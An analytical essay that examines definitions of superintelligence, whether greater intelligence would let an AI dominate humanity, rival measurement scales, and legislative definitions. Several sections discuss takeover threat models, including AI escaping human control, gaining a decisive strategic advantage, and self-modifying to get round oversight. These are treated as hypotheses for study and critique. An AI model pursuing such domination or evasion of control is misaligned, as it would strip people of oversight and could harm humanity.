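# How much smarter than humans an AI would have to be to dominate them, and whether superintelligence means godlike powers

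## Intelligence, superintelligence and power

A superintelligence is a hypothetical mind that far exceeds human minds at nearly every kind of intellectual work. The idea appears mostly in the literature on artificial intelligence, but an enhanced human brain could also qualify. Mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the 1950s over whether anyone could build such a mind and what it could do. On the second question, some writers expect that a superintelligence could overpower all of humanity, and some describe it as godlike. Others doubt that intelligence can achieve much without money, allies, machinery and time. Much of the disagreement comes from people using "intelligence" and "power" to mean different things, so both terms need to be defined first.

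### What "intelligence" means here

Intelligence has no standard definition. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) gathered about seventy from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. These include Marvin Minsky's "the ability to solve hard problems" and Edwin Boring's remark that intelligence is whatever intelligence tests measure. Legg and Hutter used the features that recur to write their own definition, "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that perceives and acts, and an environment is any situation it has to act in, from a chess game to a labour market. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), which compares several such proposals, places this one among the closest to a consensus.

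Intelligence in this sense depends on breadth, so a program that beats everybody at chess but can do nothing else has very little of it. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the longer paper in which Legg and Hutter prepare for a mathematical version of the definition, adds that the agent has to cope with possibilities it cannot fully anticipate, which makes learning and adapting very important.

Knowledge is what a mind has already learnt. Some of the definitions in the collection include it in intelligence, which the psychologist V. A. C. Henmon defined as "the capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed". Others separate the two and treat intelligence as how much a mind can do with limited means. The AI researcher Pei Wang defines it as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources, and Ray Kurzweil as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time.

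A thought experiment in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, shows why it is useful to distinguish intelligence from knowledge. Someone sent a thousand years into the past with all the modern knowledge and technology she wanted could conceivably reach a dominant level of wealth and power. Her advantage would come from what she knew and carried, since her brain would be no better than her neighbours' brains. MIRI uses the case to argue that a mind that thinks a million times faster than a human, and so could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour, might build up a comparable lead by itself. That is a reason to think that intelligence can produce knowledge, given time and something to learn from, but not that the two are the same.

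Resources are whatever an agent can draw on outside its own mind, such as money, land, factories, soldiers and followers. For an AI, the boundary is less clear with computing hardware, which it could buy or seize but also uses to think.

Power is the ability to bring about chosen outcomes in the world, including against opposition. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence is similar, since it also concerns getting what one is after. But as MIRI points out, if "intelligence" is just a name for one kind of power, the claim that more intelligence brings more power becomes trivial. Intelligence concerns how well an agent would do across many situations, most of which it will never meet, while power depends on the assets and enemies it has in its actual situation. A brilliant prisoner in a locked cell has little power, and a dull heir to a large army has plenty. John McCarthy, one of the founders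 of AI research, drew this distinction in a definition that Legg and Hutter reprint. He called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world," which excludes the parts that come from muscle, money, position and luck.

### From "ultraintelligent" to "superintelligent"

The first well-known definition of superintelligence comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) imagines a machine that would "far surpass" even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. That work includes designing machines, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good predicted an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Writers now usually call this recursive self-improvement, and it is one way a wide gap might open. Good also called the first such machine the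 last invention that humans need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Gizmodo quotes the sentence with its condition, but organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* drops the condition without marking the cut. The omission matters because Good evidently did not think an intelligent machine would automatically be docile.

Most people now use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which he first worded in the late 1990s. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, and he counted social skills and wisdom among them as well as creativity in science. He left open what such an intellect would consist of and whether it would be conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not intellects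 and, although they can do things that no single person can, they do much worse than one brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. In an online *FAQ* (1998), he replaced "much smarter than" with "greatly outperforms". His book *Superintelligence* (2014) has the wording now in common use, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field that matters to us.

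Each of these definitions compares a machine with humans. Like "tall", "superintelligent" describes something relative to a population and doesn't specify an absolute level. A machine could satisfy Good's definition or any of Bostrom's and still be very far from the best that physics permits. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reports that later writers have set the threshold at different levels, some as high as the combined intelligence of humanity.

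There is at least one exception. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) defines superintelligence as a mind with arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or arbitrarily large amounts of computing power and memory, limited only by the laws of physics. This definition is convenient for proving limits, since no lesser mind can do what such a mind cannot. But it describes a far more extreme mind than Good or Bostrom defined, and it is easy to switch from one meaning to the other without noticing.

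### The argument in four premises

The step from outstripping humans to ruling them is short on the page. Alan Turing took it in 1951. In the passage that Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes, Turing expected that machines "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers" and that at some stage they would take control. The Alignment Forum's *Superintelligence* entry goes directly from such a being's intelligence to the likelihood that humanity could not control it. Bostrom (2006), in *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*, puts in a little more, writing that a superintelligence may become "unstoppably powerful because of its intellectual superiority" and because of the technologies it could develop. Written out in full, the reasoning has three steps, and a fourth claim often travels with them:

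1. An AI could exceed humans in intelligence by a wide margin.
2. A wide margin in intelligence gives a wide margin in power.
3. That margin in power would be enough to dominate humanity.
4. Such a system would be close to all-knowing and all-powerful.

Dominating humanity here means being able to impose one's will on people who can no longer stop it or reverse the situation. Bostrom calls an advantage of that size a "decisive strategic advantage".

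Premise 1 would fail if humans already stood near the top of what is possible. Few people defend that view, and even Heninger and Johnson, who set out to find limits, call it a bit suspicious. Premise 2 is easier to challenge. Ernest Davis (2014), a computer scientist at New York University, disputes it in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, his review of Bostrom's book. He observes that animal brains grew enormously in size and complexity before humans appeared, without a spectacular gain in power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence's relation to us with a human's relation to a mouse, and Davis asks what happens if it is more like an elephant's relation to a mouse. Premise 3 can fail even when premise 2 holds, because a large advantage over any one person or company might still not be enough against eight billion people who start out with nearly all the land, factories and weapons.

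Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion on advanced AI into three "doctrines", which divide roughly along the same lines. The dominance doctrine holds that whoever first builds superintelligence will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. The extinction doctrine holds that the system itself will escape control and end or permanently disempower humanity. Both camps accept that a superintelligence would have enough power to overwhelm its opponents, but they differ over who would direct it, and neither position depends on premise 4. Adherents of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much of the work that humans do, but not to gain new abilities that would overturn the military or political order, so they stop short of premise 3. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as normal technology* objects at an earlier step, to picturing AI as something like a separate species rather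 than as a tool that people can and should keep under their control.

A more technical complaint is that the meaning of "intelligence" shifts during the argument. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* finds three senses of it in Bostrom's book: the ability to perform most human cognitive tasks, a quantity on a single scale, and skill at prediction and planning. It argues that runaway self-improvement is plausible only if intelligence is a single quantity that can feed its own growth, while the practical "superpowers" Bostrom lists, such as hacking, strategy and social manipulation, are plausible only for a machine with the whole human range of abilities. MIRI, answering a similar complaint from Davis, says that Bostrom uses the single scale as a simplification and would accept a profile of many separate abilities instead. The philosopher David Chalmers has stated the case for an intelligence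 explosion without the word "intelligence", starting from skill at programming.

That answer seems fair as far as the four premises go, since none of them is about how fast the gap would open. But the complaint does show that the abilities in which the AI excels under premise 1 have to be the same ones that yield power under premise 2. Machines have been far better than humans at arithmetic for decades, and that alone has never given a machine power over anyone.

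### Domination without omnipotence

Premise 3 compares two parties. Premise 4 compares one party with the limits of the possible. The difference is easier to see in symbols. Take some task, and suppose that there is a sensible scale for it (often a large supposition). Write *h* for how well humans do the task, *a* for how well the AI does it, and *c* for the ceiling, the best that any mind could do under the laws of physics. For a superhuman AI,

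*h* < *a* ≤ *c*.

Premise 3 depends on the gap *a* − *h* on the tasks that would decide a conflict. Premise 4 requires *a* to be close to *c*, and *c* to be so high that reaching it would look like omniscience or omnipotence. A low ceiling on some task therefore refutes premise 4 for that task. It also limits the gap, because *a* − *h* can never exceed *c* − *h*, the room left above humans, which the literature calls headroom. But this weakens premise 3 only if humans are already near the ceiling and the task matters in a conflict. For example, two fund managers may both be hopeless at forecasting share prices a year ahead, but the one who reads accounts faster and makes fewer mistakes can still profit at the other's expense.

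An all-powerful AI could dominate humanity, so premise 4, if true, would establish premise 3. But premise 3 does not imply premise 4, so refuting premise 4 removes only one of the possible grounds for premise 3.

Critics tend to overreach on this point. Davis accuses Bostrom of assuming that "large intelligence entails virtual omnipotence", citing the idea that an AI could outsmart the united efforts of eight billion people. But that idea is premise 3, which doesn't require omnipotence. He also cites Bostrom's forecast that a superintelligence would nearly eliminate the risks from asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics. The forecast is ambitious, but deflecting an asteroid would take engineering rather than omnipotence. MIRI replies that Bostrom never claimed omnipotence. Humans are limited in many ways but still have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees, and an AI "need not be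 magical or all-powerful" to have the same sort of advantage over us. Davis's elephant example is the better objection because it bears on premise 2, which this route to premise 3 depends on.

Heninger and Johnson meet the same difficulty from a different starting point. They assume there is ample headroom above humans, then argue that no mind could make some forecasts about chaotic systems, where tiny errors grow exponentially. In the LessWrong discussion of the post, *superintelligence is not omniscience*, one reader objected that these are two separate topics. He imagined an AI that could imitate ten trillion unusually smart people, each running at a hundred times human speed, with trillions of robot bodies at their disposal. It would be far above us without being omniscient. (The robot bodies are resources, not intelligence. Without them, the example still shows a great deal of headroom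 in thinking, but it shows less about power.) Heninger and Johnson grant that many tasks have ample headroom. They also suggest, in a point relevant to premise 3, that if human behaviour is partly unpredictable in principle, precise long-term manipulation of people might be harder. That would limit one route to domination without affecting the others.

### What it could do and what it would want

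All four premises are about the AI's ability, not its goals. Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence allows for this because it does not specify a goal. Psychologists had made a similar distinction long before. Cyril Burt called intelligence "intellectual and not emotional or moral" and tried to exclude a child's zeal and industry when measuring it. Bostrom goes further with his orthogonality thesis, arguing that virtually any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with virtually any final goal.

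Some people doubt that intelligence and goals are so independent. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that if intelligence covers essentially all human cognitive abilities, it includes pondering moral dilemmas and criticising one's own aims, and a mind good at those things would be very unlikely to settle on filling the universe with paperclips (a stock example of an absurd goal). A commenter replies that some of the world's most famous intellectuals have made terrible moral errors. MIRI adds that a person can understand a stranger's motives without adopting them.

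Whether anyone should fear a superintelligence depends heavily on who is right about this, but whether it could dominate humanity does not. Premise 3 would be true if the system could overrule every government on Earth, even if it were wholly benevolent, and false if it could not, even if it were hostile.

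## Smarter than whom, by how much, and at what

Bostrom's definition doesn't specify which humans a machine has to surpass, by how much, or how many tasks it may be bad at. Later writers have specified these, but their definitions differ enough that the same system could count as a superintelligence under one and fall far short under another.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026), a paper about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI with the full range of human mental abilities), doubts that anyone can answer these questions properly. It argues that "human" is an ill-defined benchmark because nobody has agreed on which tasks to include, how to combine the results, or how much time and equipment each side may use. Humans also aren't general in any strict sense, since they fail at long sums that are trivial for a machine. On this view, "human-level" is a sociological comparison and has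 no place in a theory of intelligence. That may well be right, but whether an AI could dominate people depends on the particular people and circumstances, so that question probably needs a sociological comparison, and one still has to choose which comparison to use.

### Which humans

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", a scale that ranks AI systems against skilled adults. As Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe it in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile across most tasks, an "Expert" one at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms every human. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) gives a version of the scale that reserves "artificial superintelligence" for systems that are both superhuman and general.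 The scale compares systems with individual people, so a machine only slightly better than the best person at each task would qualify as superintelligent.

"Better than all humans" can mean better than any individual or better than all humans working together. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, an October 2025 petition against building such systems, describes them as outperforming "all humans" without specifying which. The difference is large, because companies routinely design and build airliners, which no individual could do.

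In *From AGI to ASI*, another report from Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use "AGI" for a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) for one that outperforms large collectives of experts on virtually all tasks. They chose such a high standard partly to avoid having to distinguish individuals from collectives, since a single ASI might consist of millions of copies working in parallel. They judge a collective by the best that a large, well-coordinated group could achieve, whether its members share the work or leave it to the most able person among them. Leaving it to one person makes sense for tasks like writing a melody, where ten thousand people may be no better than one.

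By their minimum standard, an ASI would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and culture (including education and textbooks) of 2010. It would also finish at least about ten times sooner. A group of that size is comparable to a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. If "tens of thousands" means 30,000, the ASI has to outdo 300,000 person-years of expert work in about a year, and it has to be able to do this for almost any problem.

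Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that building superintelligence would lead to human extinction, compare AI with both individuals and real groups. In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call an AI "superhuman" if it is clearly better overall than the smartest individuals at solving problems and working out what is true, even if top humans still win at a few tasks. They call it "superintelligent" if neither individuals nor real-world groups can compete with it in any practically important domain. Real groups coordinate less well than the ideal ones that Genewein and colleagues imagine, but they have newer equipment.

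Writing "unable to compete" into the definition of superintelligence makes premise 3 true more or less by definition. War and politics are practically important domains, so a system that nobody can compete with in any such domain could dominate humanity. All the difficulty then moves to premise 1, whether anyone could build such a system. Yudkowsky and Soares don't rely on this. They call superintelligence "plausibly overkill" and think that a much less capable AI could cause human extinction. In the takeover scenario in their book, the AIs start out only weakly smarter than humans.

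### Why the technology stops at 2010

Genewein and colleagues fix the tools at 2010 because human performance changes over time. People with better tools and better education can do more, so a machine that outdid everyone in one decade might not in the next, even if it had not become any worse. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI at any task by first building an ASI and then giving it the task. If the definition allowed that, nothing could ever count as superintelligent. Genewein and colleagues judge that ten years' work, starting from 2010 tools, would not be enough for the group to build an ASI of its own.

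They also consider a rival definition, "human obsolescence", which compares an AI with humans who use that same AI. These people can always do at least as well as the AI by itself, assuming they know when not to interfere, so the AI can at most match them. Under this definition, a system is therefore an ASI when it performs virtually as well alone as it does together with a large group of humans.

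This bar could be much higher than the 2010 one, because people might still contribute something useful long after the machine had overtaken 30,000 experts with old computers. Genewein and colleagues prefer the 2010 bar because they think the word "obsolescence" is misleading. They argue that even if humans had no thinking left to add, they would still have to direct the machine's abilities toward ends they find worthwhile. That is a fair point about a machine that people control, but it would be less reassuring about one that had escaped their control, which is the case that matters for premise 3.

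Forecasters run into the same difficulty. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Lifland describes a milestone called the automated coder, an AI that could replace the whole coding staff of an AI company. His baseline is programmers who don't use AI at all, and he assumes that they lose no time adjusting to work without it. The host, Daniel Filan, replies that researchers can no longer really measure how much AI speeds people up, because nobody wants to give it up for the experiment.

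Freezing the baseline gives the term a stable meaning but makes the definition less useful for predicting the outcome of a conflict. Far more than tens of thousands of people would resist an AI, and they would use whatever they had at the time. That would very likely include other AI systems, some of which might also exceed the 2010 baseline. So a machine could meet the definition in *From AGI to ASI* and still be unable to dominate humanity. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about "overkill", a machine could also dominate humanity without meeting that definition.

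### How far above, and across how many tasks

Most definitions describe the margin over humans with an adverb. Bostrom uses "greatly", the petition uses "significantly", and Yudkowsky and Soares use "vastly". Morris and colleagues use no adverb because their definition accepts any margin over the best human.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, defines ASI numerically in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). An ASI exceeds the best humans by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. The size of that margin depends on the scale used to measure it and on who the median professional is. If a profession admits only brilliant people, its median member is close to its best, so the required margin is small. The AI Futures Project avoids this by imagining that everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance test,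 had trained professionally for the task, and taking the median of that population. An earlier version of the definition, in Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), used the actual median professional in the field and required the margin at "every" cognitive task.

Genewein and colleagues express their margin in people, years and speed. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay that argues against building AGI and superintelligence, allows for a system that outperforms humans in generality, quality, speed or some other measure. Gains on these different measures are hard to compare. A tenfold gain in speed helps a lot with translating a library, but it doesn't help a system find a proof it couldn't find at any speed.

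Nearly everybody restricts the comparison to mental work. Morris and colleagues ask for a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they count physical abilities as adding to a system's generality but don't require them. The same survey reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's criticism that Morris and colleagues' ladder has five grades of performance but only two of generality, "narrow" and "general". They propose five grades of generality as well, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are.

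The AI Futures Project has the most concrete test of breadth. An AI counts as an ASI if, placed in the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, it could take over 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States and do them better than the best human by the required margin. The test leaves out jobs like nursing and plumbing, and an AI can pass it while failing at any 5% of remote jobs. Those could be jobs that hardly affect its power, or the few that would have let it negotiate with a government.

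| Definition | Above whom | By how much | At what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Every individual human | Any margin | A wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | "All humans", singly or together | "Significantly" | Essentially all cognitive tasks |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Individuals and real-world groups | So far that they cannot compete | Every practically important domain |
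| AI Futures Project | The best humans | Twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional | Virtually all cognitive tasks, with 95% of US remote jobs as the test |
| Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts with ten years and 2010 technology | Reliably better, and about ten times faster | Virtually all tasks and domains of human activity |

### Some hard cases

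A chess engine is far better than any human at chess, but all five definitions exclude it because it lacks breadth. Morris and colleagues classify the chess programs Stockfish and AlphaZero separately, as "Superhuman Narrow AI". Researchers disagree somewhat about how far such narrow systems surpass humans. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's account of the ladder, the Go program AlphaGo is only a "Virtuoso", whereas Genewein and colleagues call it superhuman in its domain.

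A system that equals the best human expert in everything and exceeds them in nothing falls short of the top level on Morris and colleagues' scale. The AI Futures Project calls it a "top-human-expert-dominating AI", a milestone that comes before superintelligence. *Keep the Future Human* describes the most capable humans combined into one tireless worker who speaks a hundred languages, and calls the result AGI. Genewein and colleagues, however, think that a system at expert level in every area would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their AGI and their ASI.

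*Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), a game theory paper, formally defines an AI as superhuman if it outperforms a representative human player in at least one game and the human never outperforms it in any. Human experts must also not judge its play to be below average. If the representative human plays at expert level, an AI that matches the human in every game is not superhuman, but it would be if it did even slightly better in one.

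Such a system probably could not exist, though, because no person is an expert in everything. A system that matched the leading specialists in virology, contract law and metallurgy would presumably be better than any individual at tasks that need all three. It might still be no better than a well-run team of those specialists, so whether it counts as smarter than humans depends on whether it is compared with individuals or with teams.

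A million copies of an average office worker have quantity without quality. Each copy is only "Competent" on Morris and colleagues' ladder, and none comes near the best humans, so the AI Futures Project's definition excludes them as well. Genewein and colleagues would judge the million as one system and ask whether it outperforms tens of thousands of experts. It easily might on work that divides into small pieces, such as reading a billion pages of records, but adding more average mathematicians may never be enough to prove a hard theorem. The million copies fail Genewein and colleagues' standard because it applies to virtually all tasks.

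They might not stay average for long, however. Genewein and colleagues point out that digital minds can share what they learn at high bandwidth, and that a developer can train one copy as a specialist and then duplicate it as often as needed. Human workers can do neither. Kokotajlo and Lifland include numbers and speed in their milestones from the start. A company with their "superhuman coder" could run thirty times as many copies of it as it has researchers, each doing coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best programmer. The large gains in quality come only in later milestones. A million tireless workers would be formidable under anyone's command, whether or not they amounted to a superintelligence.

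The most realistic case is a system far above humans in mathematics and below them elsewhere. Genewein and colleagues say current models are already superhuman in many respects but not general enough, and they expect that abilities may stay uneven as AI improves. Definitions that require superiority at "virtually all" tasks exclude such a system. If its abilities are combined into a single score, whether it qualifies depends on how they are combined. Legg and Hutter's mathematical measure of intelligence averages performance over all computable tasks, giving more weight to simple ones, so a great strength can make up for a weakness. Genewein and colleagues take inspiration from that measure but add a separate requirement for breadth.

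Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, deliberately prevents strengths from compensating for weaknesses. He scores ten abilities from 0 to 1 and multiplies them together in a geometric mean, which with equal weights is

*C* = (*x*₁ · *x*₂ · … · *x*₁₀)^(1/10).

A system that scores 1 on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth has an ordinary average of 0.9, but here it gets 0 because the scores are multiplied. Chojecki also caps each score at 1, which he suggests could represent the performance of an expert team. A system a thousand times better than that team at mathematics would then get the same mathematics score as the team.

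Neither way of combining scores is much use for premise 3, because it matters which ability the AI lacks. An AI that could not write poetry could have the same score as one that could not tell when people were deceiving it. The first would hardly be handicapped in a struggle for power, but the second might lose.

### Definitions in petitions and bills

Vagueness that is tolerable in a campaign would be a serious problem in a criminal law. The sentence that people sign in the *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific agreement that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support, but it doesn't define superintelligence. The phrase about outperforming all humans "on essentially all cognitive tasks" comes from an introductory paragraph describing what the leading AI companies say they want to build.

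The campaign's launch announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses the looser wording "all humans at most cognitive tasks" and omits "significantly". In it, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio warns of systems that could surpass "most individuals across most cognitive tasks" within a few years, which would satisfy neither wording. A U.S. Senate draft (2026) of a bill to halt data centre construction quotes the petition's call for a prohibition among its findings. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the bill the day after the draft as the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

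Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that has three characteristics, or could easily be modified to have them. It can work autonomously for long stretches towards broad objectives, it can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks, and it has at least the potential to modify itself in ways that could plausibly get round human control.

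This definition requires no margin above humans, so the all-round expert would easily meet the performance condition. A system that only matched the average human might meet it too, since the senators don't specify which humans they mean. But an AI far beyond any expert would not be a superintelligence under the bill if it couldn't change itself.

Very little in the bill depends on its definition of superintelligence, because developers' obligations are based on the amount of computation used in training, which is easier to measure. Any developer of a system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to join a federal testing programme, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day. The definition mainly determines what the Department of Energy would watch for. If a superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the department would have to propose ways of preventing or managing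 it, possibly including nationalisation. In February 2026, AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, still listed the Senate bill as proposed and not enacted.

Another bill, the House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), contains a test that weighs a frontier model's expected benefits against its "catastrophic risk", based on the probability and size of each. A regulator could in principle apply that test without deciding whether the model was smarter than anyone.

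Far more would depend on the definition in the bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026. Under the bill, as they summarize it in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, nobody could develop or deploy an artificial superintelligence, and a new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any that existed. Individuals who broke the ban would face up to twenty years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The full text was not yet out that day, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), so the final wording may differ.

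Under one of the summary's two alternative tests, an AI qualifies if it matches or exceeds human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks. This is weaker than the Hawley-Blumenthal wording, which requires most of them, and like that wording it sets no margin and names no reference group. A good deal of software already on sale might be illegal if a court used the median person as its standard, but much less would be if it used the best experts. The summary alone doesn't rule out a permanent ban on every capable chatbot, though Sanders and Casar presumably don't intend one, since the bill also has a separate, temporary pause on advanced AI that would end once a regulator had rules in place.

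A system also qualifies if it is capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government. This clause sets no minimum for breadth or general intelligence. A system that was very good at cyberattacks and mediocre at everything else could be a superintelligence under it, if cyberattacks were enough to disempower humanity. Sanders and Casar define the term here by power instead of by comparison with human minds, so a court would have to decide whether premise 3 was true of a particular machine before deciding whether the machine was legal.

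## Measuring how far a mind is above humans

Most definitions of superintelligence require a margin over humans, and measuring that margin requires a scale. We can say that one object is twice as heavy as another because weight starts at zero and every kilogram is the same amount. The usual measures of intelligence don't support claims like "twice as smart", and people who make such claims rarely have a scale in mind.

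### IQ, Elo and time

An IQ score describes a person's place among other people. Test designers convert the raw marks so that the population's average is 100 and its standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15. Someone who scores 130 has done better than about 98% of people, but she isn't 30% more intelligent than the average person in any useful sense. The scale also breaks down far above the human range. On the same curve, an IQ of 200 would belong to about one person in 76 billion. There aren't that many people to compare anyone with, so an IQ of 1,000 for a machine would have no definite meaning.

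Chess players use the Elo system, which predicts results from the difference between two ratings. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal players each expect 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91, ten times what the weaker player expects. Adding a thousand points to everybody's rating would change none of these predictions, so a player rated 2,800 isn't twice as good as one rated 1,400. But a gap of 400 points has the same meaning between two beginners as between two grandmasters, and IQ offers nothing like that.

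Time does have a true zero, so a translator who needs two hours for a job that takes her colleague four is twice as fast. But the comparison only works if both can finish the job to the same standard.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, uses the length of tasks instead. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. The AI Futures Project bases its forecasts on this measure but expects the trend to reach infinity eventually, because an AI that outperformed humans at tasks of every length would have no finite time horizon. So time horizons can track an AI's approach to human level, but they are much less useful for measuring how far above that level it has gone.

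### Twice the gap on different scales

The AI Futures Project's own definition of superintelligence, which requires an AI to exceed the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, gives very different results on different scales. Suppose that the median chess professional has a rating of 2,400 and the best human 2,850. The gap is 450 points, so the threshold is 2,850 + 900 = 3,750. Against the best human, a machine at that level would have an expected score of

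1 / (1 + 10^(−900/400)) ≈ 0.994.

If it never lost, it would give up about one draw in every ninety games.

This is a demanding standard. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, gives a rating of 3,558 for the best chess engine of July 2020 and 2,882 for the highest-rated human in history. Engines and people mostly earn their ratings against different opponents, but taken at face value, these ratings imply that the engine would score about 98 points in a hundred games against that human, even though its rating is below 3,750.

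If the median professional finishes a task in 30 hours and the best finishes it in 10, the gap is 20 hours. A superintelligence that has to beat the best professional by twice that gap would have to finish in 10 − 40 = −30 hours, which is impossible. Treating the gap as a ratio avoids this. The best professional is three times as fast as the median one, and doubling the gap means applying that ratio twice, so the AI has to be 3 × 3 = 9 times as fast as the best professional and finish in about 1.1 hours. Measuring the gap in output gives a third answer. In 30 hours the median professional completes one such task and the best completes three, a gap of two, so the AI has to complete 3 + 4 = 7, or one every 4.3 hours.

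All three calculations use the same people and the same task. The ratio seems the most natural choice, and Elo works similarly because every 400 points multiplies the ratio of expected scores by ten. But anyone who uses "twice the gap" in a forecast or a law would also have to specify the scale.

### An absolute scale that nobody can compute

IQ, Elo and time horizons all depend on humans or on other players. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter tried to define a scale that depends on neither. In their model, each time an agent acts, its environment returns an observation and a reward, a number that shows how well the agent is doing. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for being right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice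 and change her guess.

An agent *π* then has the score

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) · *V*(*π*, *μ*),

where the sum runs over every environment *μ* whose behaviour a computer could calculate. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which by construction is never more than 1. *K*(*μ*), the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth.

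Legg and Hutter favour simple environments to reward agents for preferring simple explanations. Intelligence tests do much the same. The expected answer to "What follows 2, 4, 6, 8?" is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, gets a very low score because chess is a fairly complex environment and so has little weight. Legg and Hutter argue that a very basic learning program, which only keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed, would score higher. AIXI gets the highest possible score. It is a theoretical agent that considers every computable explanation of what it has seen and always picks the action with the greatest expected reward.

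Nobody can calculate these scores, because nobody can calculate *K* in general. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) traces the difficulty to the halting problem. Turing showed that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. To confirm that a program is the shortest description of an environment, one would have to rule out every shorter program, and some of those might run forever without anyone being able to tell. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the measure unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly and tries to approximate it. Genewein and colleagues report that some algorithms approximate AIXI more closely as they get more computing power, but that the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains in intelligence.

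Even with this score, a mind "twice as smart" as humans might be impossible. AIXI has the highest possible score, so if humans scored more than half of that, no mind could double the human score. Legg and Hutter don't know how humans would score. They suggest that people might not do much better than some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses.

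Genewein and colleagues also mention the criticism that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure of an AI's impact on this one. That criticism seems right for premise 3, the claim that an AI's margin in power would be enough to dominate humanity. An AI could raise its score by mastering environments that don't exist, without becoming any harder to defeat in the real world.

### Speed, numbers and quality

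Bostrom's book distinguishes between speed, collective and quality superintelligence rather than using a single scale. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to his chapter on the subject, a speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster, and the outside world would seem very slow to it. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and people can improve it by adding more of them or organising them better. *Quality superintelligence*, an online reference entry by Pablo and Leo, defines a quality superintelligence as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent". It can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all.

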